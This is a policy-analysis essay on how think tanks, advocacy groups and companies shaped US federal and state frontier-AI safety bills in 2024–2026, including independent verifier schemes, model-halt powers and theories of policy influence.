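The assessors would be more independent of the industry than of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that such centres must have a long-term strategic relationship with their sponsoring agency. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so an assessor that criticised the NSA's tests would be criticising part of its own sponsor. It might still do so, since agencies fund these centres partly to get objective advice. Publishing even a short unclassified summary of disagreements would make it easier to check whether it did.

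### Principles, then a blueprint

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published six minimum conditions for any federal framework, including enforceable standards set by the government, tests before release and independent checks on developers. ARI admitted that principles alone "seldom make for useful legislative text" and promised a detailed proposal within days.

The group delivered it soon afterwards, following security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, noted. The blueprint applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety plan covering five dangers:

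- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation, especially by foreign states
- loss of control and other problems with autonomous systems.

The government would set minimum standards for these plans and update them regularly. Developers could propose better methods, but protection could never fall below the previous cycle's level. This rule is meant to stop companies from quietly weakening their promises. ARI accuses all three leading developers of having weakened or worked around theirs. The rule could also lock in an early mistake, so the blueprint allows technical requirements to be relaxed when safety science improves, provided the public is no less safe.

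Government examiners would check whether a developer had followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The blueprint copies part of this from banking, where the Federal Reserve keeps teams of supervisors assigned to the largest banks. Private verifiers could take over some of the work in three phases:

1. The government does every examination.
2. The government and a private verifier chosen by the developer both examine each area of risk.
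3. Two private verifiers examine each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The government would decide area by area when to move to the next phase, and would always do some examinations itself. If the private market never developed, the system could stay in the first phase. Developers' fees would go through a government-run fund, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These two payment rules address the risk that a private auditor will go easy on a client whose fees it depends on.

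The blueprint would also let a senior official halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI's limit is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days, so it would protect a company sooner from a mistaken order, but it would give officials only three days to gather evidence that will satisfy a judge who may never have encountered the technology.

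The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Until then, complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote a detailed blueprint but did not draft a bill. The blueprint allows either a single department or several agencies to do the work, calls for dedicated funding without giving an amount, and provides for penalties without setting them. The group reserved judgment on any future bill until it had seen the statutory language.

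In October ARI followed up with a separate framework for disclosing how companies use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the framework as Jay Clayton's federal task force was shaping the government's relations with developers. The August blueprint already included many of its mechanisms. Companies would report every quarter on measures such as the share of computing power they devote to autonomous research, and on whether humans can still review the results properly. The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only for work on safety, evaluation and oversight.

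### Market-oriented proposals and company drafts

In its analysis of the White House's March 2026 framework, the libertarian Cato Institute divided AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Each might need a different mix of federal and state authority. For instance, Congress could set rules for models while states controlled how a school or hospital used them. This approach is useful because the debate often treats preemption as all or nothing.

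But the layers are only a way to organise a bill. A drafter would still have to assign each one, and would face the problem of separating a model from its uses, which also arose in the June House draft.

Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) agreed with industry concerns about a patchwork of state laws, but called the White House framework "thin on details" and said Congress might never fully enact it. It still praised the framework's focus on harms rather than speculative risks.

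A law that responds to known harms is easier to write, costs less to enforce and is less likely to ban something harmless. But this approach is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because by the time the harm is known, it may be too late to prevent. A market-oriented group that took the risk seriously could still draft a policy consistent with its views, such as a liability rule or an insurance requirement that lets companies choose their own safeguards.

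Companies also write bills. In October 2026 Politico obtained one that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The bill would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would need an order from the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

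Anthropic knows more than most think tanks about how frontier models work, so its drafters may notice practical problems that others would miss. It also has an interest in the result, because the Commerce Department pushed two of Anthropic's models off the market in June without first going to court, and this bill would prevent that from happening again. A legislator can use such a text as long as someone without the same interest reads it closely. The Institute for Security and Technology did that for OpenAI's June blueprint by publishing a provision-by-provision markup.

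### How the idea of independent audits spread

Proposals for independent audits have taken more than one path from think tanks toward law. One version went from Fathom, an AI policy group, to California and Congress, and changed considerably on the way.

Fathom proposes that the government license private organisations to test AI systems. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, dates the model to work with colleagues at Fathom a decade earlier. Hadfield compares it to a crash test for cars. The verifier examines the product itself rather than only checking whether the company kept its promises.

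California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source and sponsor. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group behind it. Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, carried the bill in the state Senate.

The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much the bill changed. In an early version, the state attorney general would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These bodies would have set their own safety requirements, certified AI products that met them and withdrawn certification from products that no longer did. Developers would have had a strong reason to take part, because if a certified product injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

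By January 2026 McNerney had dropped that presumption, renamed the private bodies "independent verification organizations" and given a new state commission the job of approving them. TechNet, the industry group that later objected to the Illinois audits, complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives". This was a reasonable complaint, since the presumption had been the main incentive. Consumer lawyers also opposed the bill, so it had critics on both sides of the liability debate. The Senate still passed it by 31 to 7. Democrats held 30 seats, so at least one Republican must have voted for it.

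By June the proposed commission had seven members and the more complicated job of writing two standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the minimum standard would have been for checking compliance with state law, and the advanced one for products that went well beyond it. Ordinary auditors could have checked the minimum, while the verification organisations could also have applied the advanced standard. The final bill drops the commission and instead gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for choosing and regulating verifiers.

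Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reported that on the same day he signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The new verification system is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. McNerney also credited the governor's expert panel, which had recommended third-party evaluation, so Fathom was not the only influence on the law.

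The evidence for Fathom's link to Congress is good but less direct. Hadfield wrote in June that the House draft "builds on" the Fathom model, and the draft used the same distinctive name for the verifiers. Hadfield has a stake in the idea's success, so an account from Obernolte or Trahan would be stronger evidence. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act are clearly connected, because the same six members sponsored both and kept the verifiers.

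| | California bill, 2025 | House draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | California law, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | State attorney general | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Government Operations Agency |
| Who decides what is safe enough | The private body, under a plan the state approved | CAISI, with other officials and outside experts | The verifier, using a test of benefits against risks in the bill | Still open; working groups will help identify standards |
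| Who must use a verifier | Nobody, but certified developers gain protection in court | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Nobody |
| How often verifiers report | Every year | At least twice a year | At least every six months | Every year |

All four versions require some form of public approval for private verifiers. The biggest change is who sets the standard. California's early bill would have let the verifiers write their own requirements. The House draft gave that job to the government, and the FRONTIER Act put a test in the statute.

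Legal protection also shifted from developers to verifiers. California's early bill would have helped certified developers in court, while the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers near-immunity. Americans for Responsible Innovation would give developers no such protection, and would phase out any protection for verifiers once the public had to rely on their work. It argues that a careless verifier with no fear of a lawsuit could give everyone false confidence.

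The FRONTIER Act also sets out many of the details a licensing scheme needs. An applicant must explain its testing methods, its staff's technical qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. A licence holder can hire specialist subcontractors but remains responsible for their work. It can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, it must tell the government and the developer within seven days.

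Fathom can claim a large part in the plan for licensed verifiers, but not in every federal or state audit provision. The bill's yearly compliance audit, which resembles the one in the Illinois law, has a different history. Hadfield distinguished Fathom's model from that kind of audit, and the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill had also relied on private audits for permits.

Fathom and ARI still disagree about who should do the testing first. Hadfield argues that extra money for government testers is not enough, because nobody yet knows how to show that a powerful model is safe. A market for verification could attract investment and talent to that problem. Small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do most of this work today. ARI also sees a shortage of verifiers, but argues that the government has to start because there is no healthy market for verification.

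ARI's sequence is safer at the start because it does not leave developers unchecked while a new industry forms. But it requires the government to pay for enough skilled examiners, and CAISI's budget is small. If Congress will not spend more, Hadfield's plan may be the only one that produces testing at scale.

### A vague proposal and a usable one

ARI's minimum conditions and the FRONTIER Act both call for independent checks of the largest developers, but an aide would have much more work to do to turn one into law than the other.

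| Question | ARI's minimum conditions | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge? | One or more federal agencies | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Which developers? | Frontier developers | Those above the $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending thresholds |
| Who examines them? | The government at first, then perhaps approved private bodies | A licensed organisation that the developer hires |
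| How often? | No interval | At least every six months |
| When does the duty begin? | No date | Up to a year after the first suitable organisation gets a licence |
| What is the penalty? | "Appropriate penalties" | Up to $1 million per violation, per day |
| Who pays for the government's work? | No budget | No budget for licensing or supervising the organisations |

The vague version is useful because a senator can support it without first choosing between the Commerce and Energy departments, and a coalition can use it to judge someone else's bill. It also keeps a group from committing to a number that later turns out to be wrong.

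Every detail that a policy proposal leaves open is a decision someone will have to make later, often in a hurry and under pressure from lobbyists. Legislators who agree that developers should face an independent check may find out only when someone drafts the text that they disagree about whether a developer can choose its examiner.

The FRONTIER Act sets a specific test of benefits against risks, which assessors can apply but critics can also criticize. Such a test is still more useful to negotiators than a general promise of safety, because they can replace it without rewriting the rest of the bill.

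## Does preparing policy in advance change what becomes law?

Preparation can change what a law contains and how quickly it passes. There is much less evidence that it makes reluctant politicians act. Illinois passed its audit law within weeks, partly by borrowing from other states. Congress had several finished AI safety bills in September 2026 and passed none.

### Waiting for a window

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known theory of why preparation should matter. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* explains that he drew it from federal health and transport policy in the 1970s and 1980s. Kingdon built on an earlier account of organisations by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who described "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer", as quoted in *Garbage Can*.

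Kingdon separated policymaking into three streams that run largely independently:

- **Problems.** An accident or a new statistic makes people pay attention to something they had ignored.
- **Policies.** Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups pass ideas around, whether or not anyone in power wants them yet.
- **Politics.** An election, a change of leader or a shift in public mood gives politicians a reason to act.

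A major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that specialists may have to produce a solution before politicians notice the problem, because attention often moves on before anyone can consider the options from scratch. Successful advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as Kingdon put it (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

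On this account, a prepared policy is necessary but far from sufficient. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone uses them. A summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, lists some reasons: the crisis passes, an important person leaves, people decide that the effort is making no progress, or no single alternative emerges. The last reason means that having many competing proposals could be almost as bad as having none.

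The theory is hard to disprove, because an observer can say the window was open whenever a bill passes and closed whenever one fails. Cairney (2017) thinks the theory's flexibility is both its weakness and the reason for its popularity, and that most scholars have applied the theory superficially.

### Helping legislators who already agree

While Kingdon's theory is about timing, *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) is about which legislators a prepared policy can help. Hall and Deardorff note that lobbyists spend most of their effort on their allies, although they should concentrate on undecided legislators if they were buying votes or changing minds. Their contributions also look too small to buy much. One careful study they cite found that farm groups increased their contributions by only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, and by $130 in 1990. Legislators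 also regularly seek out groups such as the Cato Institute that have little or no campaign money to offer.

Their explanation is that lobbyists mostly give friendly legislators information, political intelligence and labour. Influencing policy takes work, and legislators have limited time and staff and care about several issues at once. Outside help lets them do more without changing what they want.

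Hall and Deardorff compare lobbying to a matching grant, which helps only a person who also contributes. Suppose a senator's office has 60 hours a month for new bills and cares about AI and rural hospitals. Writing an AI bill from scratch would take 50 hours and leave 10 for hospitals. Starting from a think tank's draft would cut the work on the AI bill to 20 hours and leave 40. An office that did not plan to spend any time on AI would gain nothing from the draft, because it would still have to find those 20 hours.

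They accept that lobbyists sometimes change minds, but think the conditions for this are uncommon. If they are right, a ready-made bill would help Josh Hawley or Ted Lieu do more about AI safety but would not win over Rand Paul. That fits the record in Congress, where most leaders of the 2026 bills had worked on AI before. It also means a think tank can easily overstate its influence by mistaking a legislator who already agreed for one it persuaded.

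### Model bills in the states

State legislatures provide the best numbers on how often outside drafts become law. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a computer comparison of nearly a million state bills with known model legislation. They found more than 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model texts. More than 2,100 of these, or about one in five, became law.

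Outside groups' wording often becomes law, but the investigation could not show that those laws passed because of the model texts. To find that out, researchers would need to know how often similar bills pass when legislators write them themselves. Even then, a legislature's leaders might have already wanted the policy and then used whatever text was available.

In a 2014 study, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez examined who uses model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together businesses and conservative state legislators. Legislators were more likely to rely on the bills when they had little time or staff and already shared the council's outlook. This is close to what Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts.

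The research applies only partly to AI. A group can offer the same bill to 50 state legislatures, but there is only one Congress, where a filibuster or veto can stop the bill. Members of Congress also have professional drafters and committee staff, so they need finished text less than part-time legislators do. The three frontier AI laws came from California, New York and Illinois, which have some of the best-staffed legislatures in the country. If legislators used outside text mainly because they lacked staff, these laws would more likely have started in a state with fewer staff, such as Utah.

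Much of the text Illinois copied came from laws that other states had already enacted. Such text has an advantage over a think tank's draft because it has already survived industry objections and a governor's review.

### What would count as influence?

Three kinds of evidence can connect an outside group to a bill: the group's text is older than the bill, the two share wording or a design that other drafters would be unlikely to choose, and the sponsor or someone in the sponsor's office says the idea came from the group. None is conclusive by itself, since two drafters can copy the same third source and a politician can credit an ally out of politeness.

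It is hard to tell whether the Center for AI Policy influenced Mitt Romney's December 2024 bill. The bill would have put a new AI office in the Commerce Department, where the Center had also concluded that one should go. The Center published its first model bill in April 2024, but Romney and three other senators published a two-page framework for AI legislation that same month, so they were already at work when the Center's text came out.

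The Center has noted the match without claiming to have caused it, and has not pointed to any shared wording. Romney's bill dealt only with the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, while the Center's also covered the risk of AI systems acting against human interests. Commerce was an obvious choice because it already had the government's AI testers and managed its export controls. Most likely, the two sets of drafters considered the same departments and independently chose Commerce. An email or a marked-up draft from Romney's office could change that conclusion.

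The same questions give firmer answers elsewhere:

| Measure | Earlier outside text | Distinctive match | Account of its origins | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney's bill, 2024 | Center for AI Policy's model bill | None identified | No known credit to the Center | Weak |
| FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, 2026 | Fathom's proposal and California's SB 813 | The name "independent verification organization" | Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea, claims the link; the sponsors have not confirmed it | Fairly good |
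| California's SB 813, 2026 | Fathom's proposal | The same basic design | A state analysis lists Fathom as the bill's source | Strong |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | California's and New York's laws | California's narrow definition of loss of control | Local reporters describe it as following both laws | Strong, but mostly from other states |

Both cases with strong evidence are state laws.

Some influence on legislation leaves no public record. The Center for AI Policy said that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, including changes to give a safety office more power and protect its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed. Outsiders cannot check the claim about the edits because the center would not name the offices. Naming them would have broken Washington's rules of discretion, and a group that did so would soon lose its contacts.

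### Six finished texts in 2024

A list from late 2024 offers a cleaner test, because its author chose the bills before knowing what would happen to them. Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, named six measures for Congress to pass in the weeks after the election and called them "carefully negotiated, bipartisan solutions". They would have:

- let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made or shared them
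- made the government's AI Safety Institute permanent
- created a foundation to help the institute's parent agency, NIST, hire scientists
- given more researchers access to computing power
- set voluntary standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA
- required human control over critical decisions about nuclear weapons.

These measures had unusually good support. More than 60 organisations, including OpenAI and Google, had endorsed the bill on the AI Safety Institute, and four former directors of NIST backed the foundation.

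Five of the six lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The nuclear measure survived in the annual defence bill, but as a statement of policy rather than a binding requirement. It was the only one that Encode had presented as part of the defence bill. Being in a bill that Congress was certain to pass seems to have helped more than a long list of endorsements.

Six measures are too few to prove much, and the previous Congress passed unusually few laws of any kind. Still, all six had a drafted text and supporters in both parties, so the five that failed must have failed for other reasons.

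### September 2026

September 2026 should have been a much better time to pass a law. The break-in at Hugging Face had given Congress a problem to point to, and legislators had several drafted bills to choose from.

In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and there were policies, but the politics was missing because President Trump was opposed and an election was coming. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) distinguishes why an issue gets onto the agenda from why governments then fail to adopt a policy. AI safety had reached the agenda but was stuck at adoption.

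A sceptic could conclude that all the drafting was wasted. Someone who did the drafting could answer that the main Senate negotiators never used a finished text, so nobody really tested one. Both are partly right. The negotiators could have picked up an existing bill, but no think tank could have settled their disagreement over how strong the law should be, so even a fully drafted bill might not have been ready for a vote.

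The number of proposals may also have made agreement harder. The existing bills relied on different departments and duties, so each had its own sponsors to defend it. This was close to Kingdon's account of how a policy window can close because no single alternative has emerged.

The chip bills came closer to Kingdon's pattern, in which proposals wait for political conditions to change. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025, but it did not advance that year. The text had been available for well over a year when the politics changed and congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the defence bill. The Center for AI Policy endorsed the act in 2025, but that does not show that the group shaped its wording.

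If the next Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, comparing its text with the bills and blueprints from before September 2026 will provide another test of whether advance preparation matters. Long shared passages would suggest that the earlier work mattered, even though it produced no law at the time. If negotiators instead write the law from scratch, drafting complete bills in advance will look less useful than the drafters hoped.

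### Are good policies "orphaned"?

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, thinks most good policy ideas never reach a legislator. In his 2025 essay series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he called these ideas "orphaned" and blamed a shortage of people to promote them.

Green-Lowe went through the public websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on AI governance in the United States. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one. After allowing for researchers who do some advocacy, he still got nearly three to one.

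The figures are rough. Green-Lowe made quick judgments about who counted and did not publish the list of names. He left out his own organisation's ten employees, whom he expected to lose their jobs. Counting them as advocates would lower the first ratio to about 3.1. But he also left out researchers in Britain whose work applies to American policy, and including them would raise the ratio.

Green-Lowe describes the value of the work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, better ideas achieve almost nothing. The formula supports moving some people into advocacy, though not as many as he would like. If Q grew in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates, splitting the same 258 people evenly would give the highest product, about 48% above the current one. Green-Lowe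 wants advocates to outnumber researchers, which would be right only if extra researchers added less than extra advocates, as he believes they now would.

His hypothetical congressional aide helps explain why. The aide works 3,000 hours a year on six areas of policy, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic. That leaves one hour a year for each proposal, or more realistically 20 to 30 minutes. The numbers are illustrative, but an aide with anything like this workload will not read a 50-page paper and turn it into a bill.

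One of the orphaned proposals Green-Lowe identified came from researchers who suggested in 2021 that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for agreeing on minimum safety standards. By his account, nobody had drafted the letter that a Justice Department official would need to sign. The proposal soon became relevant when plaintiffs sued in 2026 over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A promise from the Justice Department would not have stopped those private lawsuits, but drafting the letter in 2021 might have revealed that limitation.

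### Many ideas or a few drafts?

Some readers replied to Green-Lowe that a field should produce many ideas and write up only the best. They argued that most proposals turn out to be unworkable, and that it takes less work to learn this from a short paper than from a 50-page bill. Green-Lowe agreed that five or ten ideas for every draft could be reasonable. But he objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on the ideas as on the drafts, and he knew of no process for choosing which ideas to take further.

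*Position* (2024) argues that current regulatory proposals cannot take effect properly without more technical research on AI governance, and calls for closer cooperation between researchers and policymakers. For example, if advocates got the FRONTIER Act's test of adequate safeguards into law, researchers would still be needed to make it work.

Advocacy can also do lasting damage by attaching a cause to one party or by winning a bad law that Congress never repeals. Some safety advocates think their own side tied AI safety to the Democrats by working through President Biden's executive order, giving Republicans a reason to oppose AI safety policy as a whole. Green-Lowe responded by insisting on sponsors from both parties.

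Green-Lowe's own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, ran out of money and closed in 2025, before it could settle the argument. In about two years it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, with never more than ten full-time employees. A former employee partly blamed the Center itself, saying it had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two members of its founding team. The former employee also criticised donors for demanding more of advocacy groups than of research groups. Green-Lowe said funders had told him only that other groups were better value, without explaining how they had measured it. Outsiders pointed out that funders often know things about an organisation that they cannot publish.

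The closure is weak evidence about whether model bills work. Green-Lowe described the strategy as getting a text ready, telling people about it and preparing for a crisis, and the crisis came roughly a year after the Center shut. The Center's bill was still available, but it no longer had a staff to explain the bill to a senator or negotiate changes.

AI safety advocacy also has more money than it did. The 2026 super PAC money funded campaigns rather than meetings with aides, so it does not directly test Green-Lowe's theory. But a general lack of funds is now a weaker explanation for Congress's inaction.

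### Who pays for the help?

If outside help lets legislators do more of what they want, it matters who pays for it. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that this gave one donor's concern about extinction an unfair advantage over concerns about discrimination, competition and other problems. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so some people suspected a bias towards AI companies as well.

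Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, answered some of the criticism online in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He argued that most concrete progress on extreme AI risks had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, not from public campaigns. To show that the funding did not stop people from criticising AI companies, he posted examples of staff and grantees doing so. He corrected the list after two of the people on it turned out not to be grantees.

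In the exchange that matters most for bipartisanship, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said that Open Philanthropy sent such projects to other donors, that Horizon fellows regularly worked with Republicans, and that there were too few promising conservative groups rather than too little money for them. A critic replied that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance would discourage anyone from starting a conservative group. Muehlhauser rejected that figure, particularly for his own team.

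The critic's worry is reasonable even if the number is wrong, because a donor who gives more to one party's allies than to the other's could unintentionally make AI safety look like that party's cause.

Showing that fellows changed the law is much harder. An office that accepts an AI fellow is probably interested in AI already, so the fellow's presence cannot explain the interest. A critic would need to find a clause that the fellow wrote and that the member would not otherwise have wanted. Congress has also passed almost none of the laws these donors hoped for, which is evidence against the idea that they control it. The donors may have had more effect on which risks members talk about, but that would not appear in a statute.

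In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This is the same kind of help, but the companies have a more direct financial interest in the laws that result. Their funding is likewise a reason to look for influence, but it doesn't prove there was any.

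The influence of Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 will be easier to trace. If a future law requires a court order before the government can halt a model, as the draft does, that would suggest the law drew on it. Matching thresholds for deaths and damage would not be evidence of this, because the FRONTIER Act already used almost the same numbers.

Companies that try to stop a law leave less evidence of their influence, since there is no new wording to compare. Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act is the clearest case, though the White House also opposed the bill.

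Industry groups can also prepare their case in advance and lose. In November 2025, while House Republican leaders were considering preempting state AI laws, the Computer & Communications Industry Association published its estimate of what preemption would save. Congress still left the state laws in place.
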